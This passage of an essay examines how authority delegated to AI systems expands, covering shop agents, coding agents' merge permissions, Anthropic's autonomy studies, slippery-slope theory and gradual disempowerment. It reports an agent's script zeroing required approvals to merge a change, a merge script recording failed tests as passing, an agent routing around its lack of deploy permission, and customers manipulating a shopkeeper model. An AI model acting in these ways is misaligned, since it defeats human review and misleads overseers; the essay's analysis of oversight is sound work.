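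Im also tried safeguards that checked the evidence before each change, but they did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the cases Im traced, the summary sent to the checker omitted the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so the checker rejected valid requests. A second check can therefore lead to more refusals without preventing wrong payments.

### Project Vend

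The agents in these tests had a written policy to follow. In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs gave a model much more discretion by putting Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which were to generate profits by stocking popular products. The model could talk to customers and set prices. The trial lasted a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Employees talked the model into giving them discounts and selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

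Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The company also added an AI manager, partly to stop the shopkeeper from giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A refund or store credit gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount might have given up only part. The manager refused more than 100 of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

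If a company limits only refunds, the reverse could happen, with its agent giving out credits and discounts instead. A single limit on the combined value of all three would prevent this. The manager was also a poor choice for handling escalations because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

Fixed procedures helped more. Anthropic made the AI shopkeeper research prices and delivery times before quoting a price, showed it what each item had cost, and let it collect payment before ordering. The shop then had few weeks with a loss. The staff had been trying to trick the model for fun, so ordinary customers might have exploited it less, but professional fraudsters would have had more to gain.

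### Changes in authority over time

Project Vend's AI shopkeeper gained authority over more sales when Anthropic opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic said it opened them because employees outside San Francisco felt left out, and that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. The shopkeeper still had no access to a payment interface for buying stock, so a person had to check each purchase.

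This experiment took place in a company's own offices, where a bad decision cost little, so it is weak evidence of what a retailer would do. The τ-bench results compare models and don't track how a company's refund ceiling changes from year to year. Even together, the experiment and the τ-bench results can't show whether a good record on $50 refunds leads companies to allow $200 ones.

Staffing changes are poor evidence of whether a company has changed the limit on refunds its AI agent can issue. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is often said to have handed customer service to AI and then returned some of it to people. A company that does this may have left the agent's refund limit alone, or even raised it for the simple cases the agent kept. To find out, an outsider would need the date and amount of each change to the limit, along with the number of refunds and the error rate before each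 change.

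## Code merges and the permissions of coding agents

Software development is easier to study than retail, where outsiders can seldom see when a shop raises its refund limit. Many software projects work in public, and the sites that host their code record which account approved each change and when.

### How a change reaches the shared program

Suppose a programmer notices that a shop's website charges the wrong postage to Belfast. She corrects her own copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the correction to the version everyone shares. The site that hosts the code, often GitHub, runs automated tests, which might check that posting a $20 order to Belfast costs $4. A colleague reads the changed lines and approves them. Somebody then merges the pull request, which makes the correction part of the shared version.

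Branch protection is a group of settings that can block a merge into the shared version of the code until certain tests have passed and someone other than the author has approved the change. It can also cancel an approval if the author changes the code afterwards.

The authority to merge comes from the owner of the repository, where a project's code is stored, and in a company from the employer's rules. No general statute reserves merging for people, so an agent can do it as soon as someone gives it an account with permission. Widening that permission is also much faster than in Utah, where adding a drug to Doctronic's list takes several signatures. Manji (2026), the technical lead at the London startup Bashi AI, describes twelve weeks there in *Who Approved This?*. In September, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds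 later.

The script could do this because Manji's agents used Manji's own account, which had administrator powers. A coding agent with that access can remove the limits on its own authority, unlike Doctronic's software, which cannot amend its own contract.

Bashi was preparing for a security audit because prospective clients wanted to know how it protected their confidential financial documents. The audit standard expects a company to authorise, test and approve its changes. It does not require approval by a second person, which was Bashi's own rule.

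### Dependency bots and automatic merging

Most programs rely on packages of code that other people write and update. A dependency bot, such as GitHub's Dependabot, checks for new versions and opens a pull request to adopt them. Updating a package resembles a renewal because the project has already chosen the package. At first the bot only proposed updates, and a person approved each one.

Developers turned down or ignored many of Dependabot's pull requests. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) found that they merged between 70% and 76%, depending on the type of update. They agreed that the bot was good at notifying them of updates but doubted that it could automate the updating. In Galaxy, an open-source platform for scientific computing, developers merged 69% of Dependabot's pull requests and 89% of those people wrote, according to *Understanding Maintenance and Support in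 a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026). Some of the bot's unmerged requests were probably not mistakes, since a newer version can make an update pointless before anyone looks at it.

The next step was to merge the safest updates automatically. Many packages number their versions so that a move from 4.1 to 4.2 should not break anything, while a move from 4.2 to 5.0 might. A team can therefore set a rule that merges minor updates once the tests pass. A person still approves the rule and each major update but no longer reviews the minor ones.

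The tests are then the only check, and they usually show whether the program still does what it should, but not whether it also does something else. A minor update that secretly copies customers' passwords could pass every test. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, lists poisoned dependencies among the main threats the company designs against (*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*).

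Automatic merging also fails if the software misreads the test results. On 1 October, Bashi had suspended branch protection for an emergency, and its merge script checked a summary status instead of the required test. The script merged four pull requests and recorded them as passing, although three had failed the test and it had not started on the fourth.

### Agents that write whole changes

A coding agent can fix a bug or add a feature from a short description. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes an agent that opens a pull request and asks for a review, after which the user makes the final decision. A person still approves the whole change but may not have written any of it.

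*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collected 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had produced by August 2025. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 7,156 from popular projects and found that acceptance rates ranged from 61.6% for the agent Devin to 77.9% for OpenAI's Codex.

These rates are hard to compare with those for human work, because people who use agents may work on projects that merge almost everything. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) shows how much the project matters for infrastructure code, the files that set up servers and networks. Developers merged 87.4% of pull requests from undisclosed agents, 8.5 percentage points more than for human work. Within the same project, however, they merged these pull requests 4 points less often than human ones. When the pull request disclosed the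 agent, the gap was 10.4 points. Within a project, then, developers seem to be somewhat harder on agents, or the agents' work is somewhat worse.

Many of the merged changes had no visible feedback from anyone but the submitter. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reported that 79% of agent pull requests in a later version of AIDev, and 49% in another large dataset, were merged without a comment or review from anyone else. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the account that submitted a pull request also merged it in 77.5% of cases for agents and 57.6% for people.

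*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that some agents, including Codex and Claude Code, submit their work from the account of the developer who started them. So although the second finding can look like agents approving their own work, in many cases a developer asked for the change and then merged it. The log doesn't show how much of the change the developer read before merging it.

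Some reviews are missing because the projects are small, and a lone developer has nobody to ask for one. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 18,375 agent-supported pull requests with 95,759 human ones in 391 Java repositories with a median of three contributors. Developers merged the agent-supported pull requests after a median of 0.6 hours and the human ones after a median of 9.7 hours.

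Yet agents' work also seems to get less scrutiny than humans' in similar circumstances. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* found that, among contributors without special privileges in a project, someone else reviewed 82.7% of human pull requests but only 63.6% of agents'. The difference remained after the study controlled for the size of the change, whether it included tests and the project's popularity.

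### Agents that review and merge

*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) examined pull requests and classified the approver as an agent in only 54 merges, or 0.24%. In 33 of those, a person had finished a review first. The remaining 21 might still have followed a rule that a person set up, because the logs show which account merged a change but not who decided to merge it.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that AI alone reviewed 57.6% of the agent pull requests that received any review, while people alone reviewed 8.1%. AI reviewers can catch things that people skim past. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but would have stopped people from logging in to a service.

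When an AI reviewer only comments on a code change, a person still decides whether to merge it, but an AI reviewer's approval can settle that decision. GitHub began allowing such approvals in September 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), an administrator can let Copilot's approval count towards the number a project requires. The setting is off by default and can be limited to chosen files. For example, an administrator who turns it on for a folder of help pages chooses the folder but does not approve each change to the pages.

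Anthropic has gone further with its own code. Clinton reports that Claude, the company's AI model, writes about 80% of the code it merges, and that an internal agent merges more than half of all code. Some parts of the codebase still require human approval. Elsewhere, people check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes. A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", in which it comments and a person approves, while staff try to slip malicious changes past it. These stages resemble Utah's, but Anthropic deliberately tests for mistakes instead of waiting for them to appear in ordinary cases.

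Clinton also cites Intercom, a customer service software company that approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. This is encouraging, but Intercom presumably chose the safest 19%, and other improvements could have reduced the downtime.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents will replace most human inspection. People would approve only high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. This would work best where teams can identify risky changes in advance, but Anthropic's login example shows that one line can cause serious damage.

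### Approvals in a person's name

Bashi's branch protection worked as intended from 3 October to 16 October. All 263 merges into the shared version, excluding those by dependency bots, had passed the required test and been approved by an account other than the author's. In 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account.

Manji had made some of these decisions and told an agent to pass them on, but left others to the agents, and nobody recorded which were which. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change showed signs that an agent had helped to write it, so an auditor would see one person checking another's work when agents might have done both jobs. The figures come from one three-person team, but any company whose agents share their users' accounts could have the same problem.

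Human approvals can also mean less than they appear to. One of Bashi's engineers approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fixed a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix.

### When output outgrows review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company whose chief technology officer in June 2025 set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data include 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

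Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. He and colleagues estimated AI's part in this by comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI with the output, over the same months, of developers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that adopting and using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across the whole company at once, so they could not tell how much of it came from AI.

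The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests. The table applies the reported percentages to a company that began with 100 pull requests a month.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

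People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Many of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

On this account, AI took over more of the reviewing because people could not keep up, rather than because it had passed a test. Before the rise in volume, 90% of the changes that people reviewed with comments were finished within about 63 hours, compared with about 73 hours in 2026. The company therefore saved time mainly by sending fewer changes to human reviewers.

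The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers reverse a change only if they notice a problem, so the figure would not reflect undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to modify in two years.

### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

An agent may run dozens of commands on a developer's computer, such as editing files and running tests, before it opens a pull request. At the time of Anthropic's study, its coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked users to approve each action, but they could also approve everything in advance.

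Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported how often users automatically approved everything a coding agent did, using data on people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the rate was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops.

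Most turns remained short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted at least 25 minutes in October 2025 and at least 45 minutes in January 2026. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it did this more often than users interrupted it. These pauses are a useful safeguard, but like escalation in Utah, they depend on the software detecting that it needs help.

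Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The true figures may be lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

### Why experienced users approve more automatically

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users, instead of approving every step, let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions fits this explanation but is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, but once they have approved everything in advance, they can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people stopped the agent less often overall.

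The rise is also small, as The Decoder pointed out, and leaves about 91% of turns uninterrupted. In a sample of interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many interruptions therefore helped the agent do its task and did not prevent harm.

A less comfortable explanation is that people come to trust the agent more than they should. The autonomy study cannot settle this, because it does not compare automatic approval with the number of harmful actions that users failed to stop. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment in which the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the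 time. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is a sign of automation complacency, the inattention that sets in when a system usually works.

If real users behave like the testers, those who stop approving each action lose very little protection. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, but real users approve 97% of requests for single actions too. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few meaningful decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

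Better models could also explain the trend. Someone who signed up in late September 2025 reached their 750th session months later, and Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November, so that user might have trusted the agent more because it had become more trustworthy. Anthropic notes that the longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each release, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation for longer turns. They could still be a reason for more automatic approval.

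Finally, the people who reach 750 sessions are unusual. The study appeared five months after the first of them signed up, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always use automatic approval and the other 800 never do. If 100 of the first group and 150 of the second reach 750 sessions, the rate of automatic approval doubles from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour.

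All four explanations probably contribute. Anthropic could distinguish them better by following the same people over time, as He and colleagues did with developers' output, and by measuring how many harmful actions each method of supervision stopped. The published trends show that experienced users give the agent more freedom, but not whether the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

Users' choices will be harder to interpret because Anthropic changed the default. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which an AI check blocks risky actions and allows the rest. In the experiment, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. By June, people were already starting a quarter of sessions with permission checks switched off. Auto mode adds a safeguard for them, but it removes human approval from the sessions of people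 who used to approve each action. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### From merging to deployment and spending

Deployment puts a new version of a program into use. In some teams, merging a change deploys it automatically, so an agent that can merge can also deploy without separate permission. At Bashi, any change that entered the production branch, the version customers use, went live automatically. By mid-October, 43 of the 71 merges that relied on agents' approvals had reached the production branch.

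Anthropic tries to keep writing a fix separate from deploying it. When something breaks, Clinton writes, an agent reads the logs, finds the cause and sometimes writes a fix, but it has no permission to deploy it. After a model upgrade, the agent asked another Claude agent that could write code to push the fix. Anthropic had not restricted what the first agent could ask other agents to do, but a human review stopped the push.

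There is less evidence about spending. Anthropic's autonomy study found agents that appeared to trade cryptocurrency with little human direction, but it could not establish whether the trades were real. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone let these agents trade because agents had a good record of merging code.

Agents can also spend money through the code they merge. One line in an infrastructure file can rent 100 servers, even if the agent has no payment card. A spending cap in the cloud account would limit the cost, just as a ceiling in the payment system limits refunds.

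Running the agents also costs money. At the company He and colleagues studied, which set no limit on AI use, average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. People chose to use the agents, but an agent that works for 45 minutes without asking permission can run up a larger bill before anyone checks.

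## Why a small grant of authority grows or stays small

A larger grant of authority may follow a small one because the small one made it easier, or because the software improved and the larger grant would have come anyway. Outside observers may not be able to tell which happened. Utah moved from renewals to first prescriptions within a year, but that sequence alone does not show that the first permission caused the second.

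### How one decision makes another more likely

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as a case in which a decision that someone finds appealing materially raises the chance that others will later make a decision that person opposes. This can happen even when the two decisions are easy to tell apart. Anyone can distinguish renewing a drug from starting one, but the people who decide later may still let an AI system do both. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another law review article, points out that the second decision does not have to be inevitable.

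The first step can make the next one cheaper. In Volokh's example, a city considers putting cameras on street lamps. Of its voters, 20% oppose any cameras, 20% want cameras whose tapes the police soon erase, and 60% want face recognition and a permanent archive. In each of the last two groups, 30% think the cameras cost too much. Only 42% would vote for the full system if the city proposed it at once, but 56% vote for the modest one, because people who want either version support it. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears and 60% vote to add face recognition. The voters who wanted only the modest system have helped bring about the full system they opposed, although nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

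A small grant of authority to software is probably most likely to grow because it makes the next grant less expensive, since much of the cost comes before the first decision. Identity checks and pharmacy connections built for renewals can also be used for first prescriptions. Volokh adds that experience reduces risk, because a government that has already made its early mistakes on a small program can run a larger one more safely.

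The first step can also change attitudes. Few people have time to study AI prescribing, so they may reasonably take its legality as a sign that experts found it safe. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest when the subject is complex, people lack firm views and they trust the institution that decided. The effect also depends heavily on how people remember the decision. "Software may prescribe" is easier to remember than "software may renew listed drugs while doctors check", and it supports giving software far more authority.

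People may also misjudge how the first step went. Volokh warns that a policy's benefits can be easier to see than its drawbacks, and that its evaluators may want it to succeed. Both concerns apply in Utah. Patients notice a faster refill, but harm may go unreported, and Doctronic's own doctors score its software.

Appeals to equal treatment persuade people who dislike a compromise more than either extreme. Some voters who oppose all school vouchers, for example, would still rather fund every private school than exclude religious ones. Once one company may renew prescriptions, a rival can ask why it may not. This argument is more useful for extending the authority to other companies than to other tasks, because a company that wants to diagnose patients is asking for something its competitor doesn't have.

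Small changes also attract little attention. Volokh notes that reporters are less likely to cover the sixth or seventh step in a sequence than the first. A regulator that cut human review from 10% of cases to 2% in one step might have to explain itself in public, but four annual cuts of two percentage points could reach the same level with hardly any debate.

Finally, legislators who see a movement win infer that it is strong and become less willing to oppose its next proposal, which is what people usually mean by political momentum. The movement's actual power may grow too, because a new permission creates companies, employees and customers with a reason to defend and extend it.

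Volokh relied heavily on hypothetical cases and wrote that the analysis "cries out for empirical research". The article also focuses mostly on legislatures and courts, while Utah's permissions come from an administrative office. Tolerance of small changes probably matters more in Utah's case, since an office can amend a contract without a public vote. Any of these routes can also lead to less authority, because a first step that goes badly gives opponents an example to cite.

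Fear of a slippery slope can block useful first steps. A doctor might be glad for software to renew vitamin D prescriptions but still oppose a pilot that did only that, because of what it might lead to. Volokh calls the loss of such steps the slippery slope inefficiency.

### New uses for an existing system

A system can acquire a new role without a second formal decision. Suppose a clinic's renewal software stores patients' answers about their symptoms. A manager starts using the answers to choose whom to call in for a check-up, and later to decide who gets the few appointments left that week. The software now helps to ration care, although the interview it conducts hasn't changed.

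This is function creep. According to a longer abstract of *The concept of function creep*, it differs from innovation in that people have not sufficiently acknowledged the change as a transformation. If the clinic had announced the new use and asked its patients and doctors about it, the same change could have been an ordinary innovation.

Researchers disagree about what drives the process. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen contrast the view that surveillance technology spreads by its own logic with the view that creative users find new purposes for it. The second view fits the clinic better because the manager chose each new use. It is also more hopeful, since an organisation can restrict what its managers do with stored answers.

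A suspected new use can cause harm even if it doesn't exist. Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* describes a partnership between the World Food Programme and Palantir, a data company with ties to US intelligence. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the government, which might suspect them of supplying data to American agencies. The World Food Programme said that Palantir had no access to personal data, but the workers were still in danger because the government could have retaliated on suspicion alone.

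### Complacent reviewers and high agreement

Human review may not expose enough mistakes to slow this growth. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), University of Michigan professor Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies ask. Two reasons are automation complacency and workload. Green told the Financial Times that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, as quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

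Green also argues that oversight policies make faulty algorithms seem legitimate. A legislator who would never let software decide alone may agree once a person has to approve the result, even if that person catches very few errors. This matters more as human review spreads. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes it as fast becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

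Software can even gain authority because its reviewers are complacent. Suppose it gets 4% of renewals wrong, and doctors never object to a correct one. A doctor who catches 80% of the errors will agree with the software 96.8% of the time, while a tired doctor who catches 20% will agree 99.2% of the time. If the software needs 98% agreement to move to lighter review, it qualifies only with the tired doctor. Because agreement rises as doctors miss more errors, a regulator also needs to measure the share of errors they catch, for instance by adding cases with known errors to the queue.

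Anthropic's study of its coding agent found that experienced users approved more actions automatically. Some of them may have had good reason to, so less checking does not necessarily mean complacency.

### The foot-in-the-door experiments

Psychologists have tested whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned women in California and asked them a few questions about household soaps. Three days later they asked the women to let a team of five or six men spend two hours in their homes listing the women's household products. About 53% of those who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of women who heard only the large request.

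In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front gardens. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had first accepted a small sign about safe driving. Nearly half of those who had instead signed a petition about keeping California beautiful also agreed. If officials behaved the same way, a first grant of authority could make them more receptive to a second, even one that had little to do with the first.

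Foss and Dempsey listed five studies from 1966 to 1976 in which the technique had worked. In their own experiments, they asked people to give blood, a more demanding request, and found no such effect. In 1983 Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the previous 15 years of research in a meta-analysis. They found a weak effect overall, and almost half of the studies showed either no effect or the opposite one. James Dillard and colleagues also found a small effect in a second meta-analysis the next year. The effect is therefore usually smaller than in the famous California studies.

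The findings apply even less directly to institutions. The best-known explanation is that people who help once begin to see themselves as helpful and then act accordingly. A state agency has no such self-image. A different official may decide each request, and may have to give written reasons. An official who approved a pilot might still feel committed to it, which is a reason to have someone else decide whether to extend it.

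*The growth of policies, rules, and regulations* (Hinterleitner, 2023) reviews research on four reasons institutions also have to expand what they do: demands from society, political competition, fragmented institutions and bureaucratic processes. These reasons are better evidence that authority will grow than the results of an experiment about garden signs.

### Growth because the systems improved

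The rival explanation is that authority grows because the software improves and evidence of its reliability accumulates. A hospital lets a junior doctor do more each year for the same reason, and few people call that a slippery slope. AI customer service agents improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, so a company that raised the limit on the refunds its agent could approve in that period might simply have been responding to the improvement.

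Both explanations predict that small grants come before large ones, so evidence that distinguishes them has to come from elsewhere.

| What to check | If the first grant drove the second | If better evidence drove it |
|---|---|---|
| When someone set the criteria | After the results came in, or never | Before the first grant took effect |
| What the evidence covers | Mostly the old task | The new task, including its hard cases |
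| What follows bad results | The authority stays or grows | The authority shrinks or pauses |
| What happens where nobody made a first grant | The larger grant comes much later, or not at all | The larger grant comes at about the same time |

The last comparison is the most informative and the hardest to make. If states with no renewal pilot allowed first prescriptions as soon as good diagnostic software appeared, Utah's earlier step probably made little difference. If only states with renewal pilots did so, the step may have mattered, although those states might already have been keener on AI.

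Reversals are easier to observe. Robodebt continued after tribunal members had ruled against its method, which is hard to explain as a response to evidence. Utah removed two drugs from the list Doctronic can renew, which shows that authority there can shrink. But a lack of reversals proves little unless somebody is looking for harm.

Both explanations can be true. A pilot produces evidence that would not otherwise exist, and it makes a larger grant more likely by showing that the larger grant is safe. Under Volokh's definition, this is a slippery slope for anyone who opposes the larger grant on principle. For everyone else, the worry is that authority will grow more than the evidence justifies.

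### Eye disease diagnosis since 2018

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas. The software then advises them to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months, and no doctor has to interpret the images.

The company tested the software on 900 people with diabetes in primary care, with targets set in advance. It had to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and clear at least 82.5% of the rest. It detected 87% and cleared 91%. The trial compared the software's results with expert readings of more detailed images, so it measured accuracy rather than agreement with a clinician.

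The authority grew in one respect. The FDA's decision created a new category of device, and later companies could get clearance by showing their products were substantially equivalent to one already in it. At least two did so within five years. This is a mild form of Volokh's cost-lowering route, because the first grant made it easier to authorise other products for the same task. The grant did not let any of the products treat the disease they detected, and software for a different eye disease would still need its own evidence.

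Use grew slowly even though the software was legal. Kevin Wu and colleagues counted only about 15,000 US insurance claims for this kind of test by June 2023, though more than 30 million Americans have diabetes. A clinic had to buy a camera, train its staff and find a way to be paid, and there was no dedicated billing code until 2021. Legal permission therefore did little to spread use where each new user faced substantial costs. An online renewal service needs no camera beyond the patient's phone, so it could spread much faster.

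### Prescribing by nurses and pharmacists

British nurses went from having no power to prescribe to having almost the same power as doctors. In 1986 a government review recommended that community nurses should prescribe from a short list. Parliament passed a law in 1992, eight pilot sites began in 1994, and district nurses and health visitors across the country followed from 1998. Officials opened a longer list to more nurses in 2002. In 2006 they let nurses and pharmacists with special training prescribe any licensed medicine within their competence, except most controlled drugs. They removed most of that restriction in 2012.

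A warning in 1986 that a short list of drugs for nurses would lead to nearly everything would have been right. This fits well with one of Volokh's routes, in which a compromise may be unstable because it is a nuisance to administer. A fixed list always left out drugs that nurses needed for patients they were already treating, and officials lengthened it several times before they replaced it with a general rule. Utah could face the same pressure over its own drug lists.

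But evidence also played a part. Researchers evaluated the early pilots and the longer list before the largest expansion, and each group of prescribers had to complete extra training. In 2016, a systematic Cochrane review of 46 studies found that nurses and pharmacists who prescribed achieved results broadly similar to doctors'. This supports the 2006 decision, although the officials who made it could not have known the review's findings.

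The United States provides something closer to a controlled comparison, because all states have access to the same research on nurse practitioners. Only about half let them practise and prescribe without a doctor's involvement, and in some states a small grant of authority stayed small for decades. The research alone can't explain why states differ, so local politics, including the strength of doctors' organisations, must explain much of the difference.

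The comparison with software is imperfect because the British expansion reached patients gradually, as individual nurses finished their courses, while a change to a program can reach all its users overnight. Britain took 20 years to go from a recommendation to a general power, which left time to find problems.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if many institutions delegate to AI at once, people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any AI system seizing power.

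Kulveit and colleagues begin with the claim that economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. They acknowledge terrible exceptions in history, but their argument depends only on the weaker claim that these systems would serve people worse without whatever now constrains them.

According to the second premise, two things do so: people steer the systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of national income and pay for labour about 60%. Retired people do little paid work and still live fairly well in many countries, but this doesn't show how a society would treat people if hardly anyone worked. Retired people live among workers who love them, vote alongside them and expect to grow old.

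According to the third premise, people lose influence as the systems depend on them less. A hundred doctors who refuse to sign unsafe renewals can stop a clinic, but they lose that power once software issues the renewals. Competition pushes firms to rely less on people, because those that insist on close human oversight may lose business to those that don't. One reply is that people could keep their influence through votes, taxes and ownership of the companies that use AI. Norway, for example, gets much of its public revenue from oil rather than its citizens' work and is still a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people could stay rich while losing their say over what the economy is for.

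The fourth premise is that AI would pursue existing bad incentives more effectively. A shop that profits from refusing valid refunds could use an agent to keep refusing them, however often customers ask. AI would also help a regulator find such a shop, so whether the premise holds depends on who adopts AI faster and for what purpose.

Fifth, problems in one system spread to others, as when rich companies spend money to weaken the rules that bind them. But connected systems can also correct each other. Courts and lawyers helped end Robodebt after the department ignored its critics. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those checks worked because people carried them out.

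The last premise is that if the systems drift far enough together, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to feed themselves. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path, in which AI takes over paid work and people can no longer afford to survive. This premise is the weakest part of the argument, because people would have to fail to reverse course at every stage, even after the harm was obvious. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A collapse in most people's incomes might well interrupt that progress by destroying the markets and political support that AI companies rely on.

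The argument therefore explains a pressure more convincingly than it predicts a catastrophe. It also adds competition to Volokh's list, because competing firms' decisions don't have to persuade anyone about the next one. Each firm can reduce human review for its own reasons, and together they may produce a result that none of them would have chosen. Renewals and refunds are weak evidence about the later premises, since people still own the companies, write the rules and can withdraw the permissions.

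### Delegating tasks and delegating government

In November 2026, leading AI companies argued in public about how far delegation should go. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes a debate about whether people should willingly step aside for AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that some people at Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced systems could eventually take over some decisions. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society and Sam Altman of OpenAI against a loss of "agency and control".

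Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to give up their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

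Amodei opposes handing government to AI, but he distinguished this from letting it carry out particular tasks. His examples, quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He thought more freedom for AI was clearly desirable in many such cases. But he also thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, to limit job losses or AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

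The distinction is clear for a car but less clear for a benefits agency, where the task is itself part of governing. Software that applies a fixed income limit carries out a rule that people made, while software that chose the limit would be making policy. A case in between would arise if a legislature let people keep their benefits after missing a deadline for "good cause", and an agency let a language model decide what counts. In a single case, the model would be completing a task. After 100,000 cases, its interpretation of "good cause" would be the policy in practice, even if no official had agreed to it.

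## Rules meant to keep authority within its limits

When a company wants more authority for its software, the existing limits hold only if somebody has the power and information to enforce them. Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended in 2026, guarantees few such limits. It requires agreements to include safeguards and limits the first term to 12 months, but it does not mention pass marks, a return to full human review or outside evaluators. Those come from individual contracts and the AI office's own practice, which a later director could change.

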